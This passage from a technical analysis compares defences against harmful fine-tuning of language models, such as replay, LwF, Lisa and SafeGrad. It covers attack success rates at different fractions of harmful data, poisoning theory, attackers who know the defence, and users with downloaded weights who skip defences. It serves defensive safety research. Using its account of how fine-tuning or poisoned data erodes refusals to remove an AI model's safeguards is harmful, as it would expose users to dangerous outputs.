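DER weakens slowly, with its ASR rising by one to two points for each extra 10% of harmful data. The formula $p/(p+w)$ gives this kind of slow rise when $w$ is large compared with $p$, because it is then close to $p/w$. With 30% harmful data, DER still solved 20.6% of the mathematics problems, against 21.4% for plain fine-tuning. Both figures are a little lower than with harmless data, partly because the harmful examples replaced mathematics problems.

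Learning without Forgetting (LwF) constrains the model only on the prompts in the user's data, so it directly protects refusals only on the harmful prompts among them. But the user's examples train the model to comply with those same prompts.

In the two-weight example, this makes the protection proportional to the harmful fraction. If $w = \beta p$, where $\beta$ is the strength of LwF's penalty, training settles at

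$$a = \frac{p}{p + \beta p} = \frac{1}{1+\beta},$$

which doesn't depend on $p$. More harmful data gets the model there sooner but takes it no further. This fits the small rise from 55.6% to 59.9%. It doesn't explain why the ASR would stay at 2.7% with 10% harmful data and then jump.

Alssum and colleagues cite earlier work in which distillation became hard to optimise when the new training data differed greatly from the original model's training data. That may be right, but it is uncertain how large the jump in ASR is and where it begins. The 10% figure is one of the LwF results that may be copying errors, so the ASR could have started to climb well before 20%. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, it was already above 11% with 10% harmful data.

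None of these sweeps measured over-refusal at more than one harmful fraction. As the harmful fraction rises, a method could keep its ASR flat by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, and these tables wouldn't show it.

### Why does Lisa do so well in one study and so badly in the other?

Lisa's ASR was 44.5% with 25% harmful data in Yi and colleagues' sweep, which used film reviews, but 7.1% with 30% harmful data in Alssum and colleagues' sweep, which used mathematics. Much of the difference comes from the task. When Yi and colleagues ran Lisa on mathematics, its ASR averaged 8.2% over the five fractions of harmful data, compared with 32.8% on reviews. Alssum and colleagues found a similar ratio at 10% harmful data, with an ASR of 1.8% on mathematics and 6.6% on reviews.

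One possible reason is that a model learns to label reviews quickly. Once it labels nearly all of them correctly, the reviews produce only small gradients, and most of the remaining user gradient comes from the harmful examples. Mathematics problems keep producing large gradients for longer. Neither study tested this explanation.

The task isn't the whole explanation. On reviews with 10% harmful data, Lisa's ASR was still 26.8% in one study and 6.6% in the other. The harmful data in Alssum and colleagues' study wasn't weaker, because plain fine-tuning on the same mixture gave an ASR of 78.3% there and 51.0% in Yi and colleagues' runs. Several other things differed:

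- **The model.** Yi and colleagues' average for Lisa on reviews was 21.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 50.2% with Llama-3-8B, where plain fine-tuning gave 53.1%. In Alssum and colleagues' runs on mathematics, it was 0.6% with Gemma-2B and 19.5% with Mistral-7B.
- **The safety data.** Alssum and colleagues took the stored examples from the dataset that had taught their model to refuse. Yi and colleagues used models that Google, Meta and Alibaba had aligned with other data.
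- **The amount of training.** Yi and colleagues' models saw each harmful example ten times, and Alssum and colleagues' models saw each one three times, though at a higher learning rate.

Lisa's settings can also matter. When Huang and colleagues tested alternation without the penalty, using safety data for nine in ten steps lowered the share of harmful answers from 51.6% (with no safety steps) to 37.3%. A different split of steps or penalty strength could therefore account for part of the remaining gap.

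I suspect the safety data matter most. SafeInstr also did better in Alssum and colleagues' runs on reviews (6.4% against 16.7%), even though its safety examples made up a smaller share of the training data there. The formula $p/(p+w)$ predicts the opposite. Replaying the data that taught the model to refuse may be more effective than replaying refusals from other sources.

### Harmful data mixed in by chance

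A company might fine-tune on old customer conversations without noticing that a few contain harmful answers. The sweeps are the best evidence about this case because their harmful examples came from a public dataset and nobody chose them to defeat a particular method. The results also apply to a user who deliberately adds harmful examples but knows nothing about the defence.

Accidental contamination would probably be well below 5% in most datasets. At 5%, SafeInstr and SafeGrad were practically tied in Yi and colleagues' tests, at 3.1% and 3.3% of 1,000 prompts. Plain replay may therefore be enough for accidental contamination, and the extra computation for gradient surgery has little benefit.

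Plain replay needs enough safety examples for the size of the dataset, because a small harmful fraction is safe only if the weight on safety is large in comparison. Suppose a provider shuffles 250 refusals into 100,000 user examples, of which 1% are harmful. Then $w$ is 0.0025 and $p$ is 0.01, and the two-weight model settles at $a = 0.8$. If the provider instead gives safety examples the same weight as user examples at every step, $w$ is 1 and $a$ is about 0.01.

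### Data chosen against a known defence

None of the sweeps includes an attacker who knows which method the provider uses and picks the training data accordingly. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) and *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) show that poisoned data can make continual learners forget earlier tasks. A low ASR on randomly chosen harmful examples is therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

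There is some theory for this case. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study learners that fit each new task while a quadratic penalty holds the weights near their previous values. The attacker knows the model and the data, and the defender chooses the penalty. Their results depend on three properties of the poisoning:

| Share of tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Pattern | Result |
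|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Limited | Consistent shift | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed share | Unlimited | Shift or noise | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Shift or noise | Defence exists |
| A fixed share | Limited | Noise only | Defence exists |

"Noise" here means changes that average out to zero, and a "shift" is a change that doesn't. "No guarantee possible" means that in some problems no penalty can ensure that the model converges to the best solution. With shifts, this happens because the defender can't tell a poisoned task from an ordinary change of task, so a penalty strong enough to block the poison would also block legitimate learning.

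In this theory, examples that consistently show compliance with harmful requests count as a shift, and limiting their size doesn't help. If this result applied directly, a provider that relied on elastic weight consolidation over many poisoned rounds would have no guarantee.

Hu and Duan's theorem applies only loosely here. They count poisoned tasks in a long sequence, whereas the harmful fraction is the share of poisoned examples within one task. Their attacker also tries to make the model worse at everything, rather than to make it comply with harmful requests. Most importantly, their defender has no trusted data from earlier tasks. A provider with stored refusals knows the right kind of answer to some harmful requests, so it can tell some poisoned examples from an innocent change of subject. The theorem doesn't cover replay methods, which Hu and Duan use only as comparisons in experiments.

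Their defence against rare attacks flags a suspicious task by comparing the last two updates to the model, so damage from older tasks doesn't distort the result. It then rejects the task by making the penalty infinite, which freezes the weights. Like projection in the two-weight example, it works by preventing the model from learning.

Replay remains mostly untested against attackers who know about it. Data like the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" conversations wouldn't count towards the harmful fraction of the training data.

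### A user who holds the weights

A user who has downloaded the model can leave out the defence and fine-tune on 100% harmful data. In both sweeps, the rows for plain fine-tuning then apply instead of the low figures for DER and SafeGrad.

Only protection already in the weights, such as the robust safety training in FRPO, could help. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, Vaccine, which trains a model before release to withstand disturbances. They note that its protection can still fail when fine-tuning takes many steps, and a user with the weights can run as many steps as their computing budget allows.
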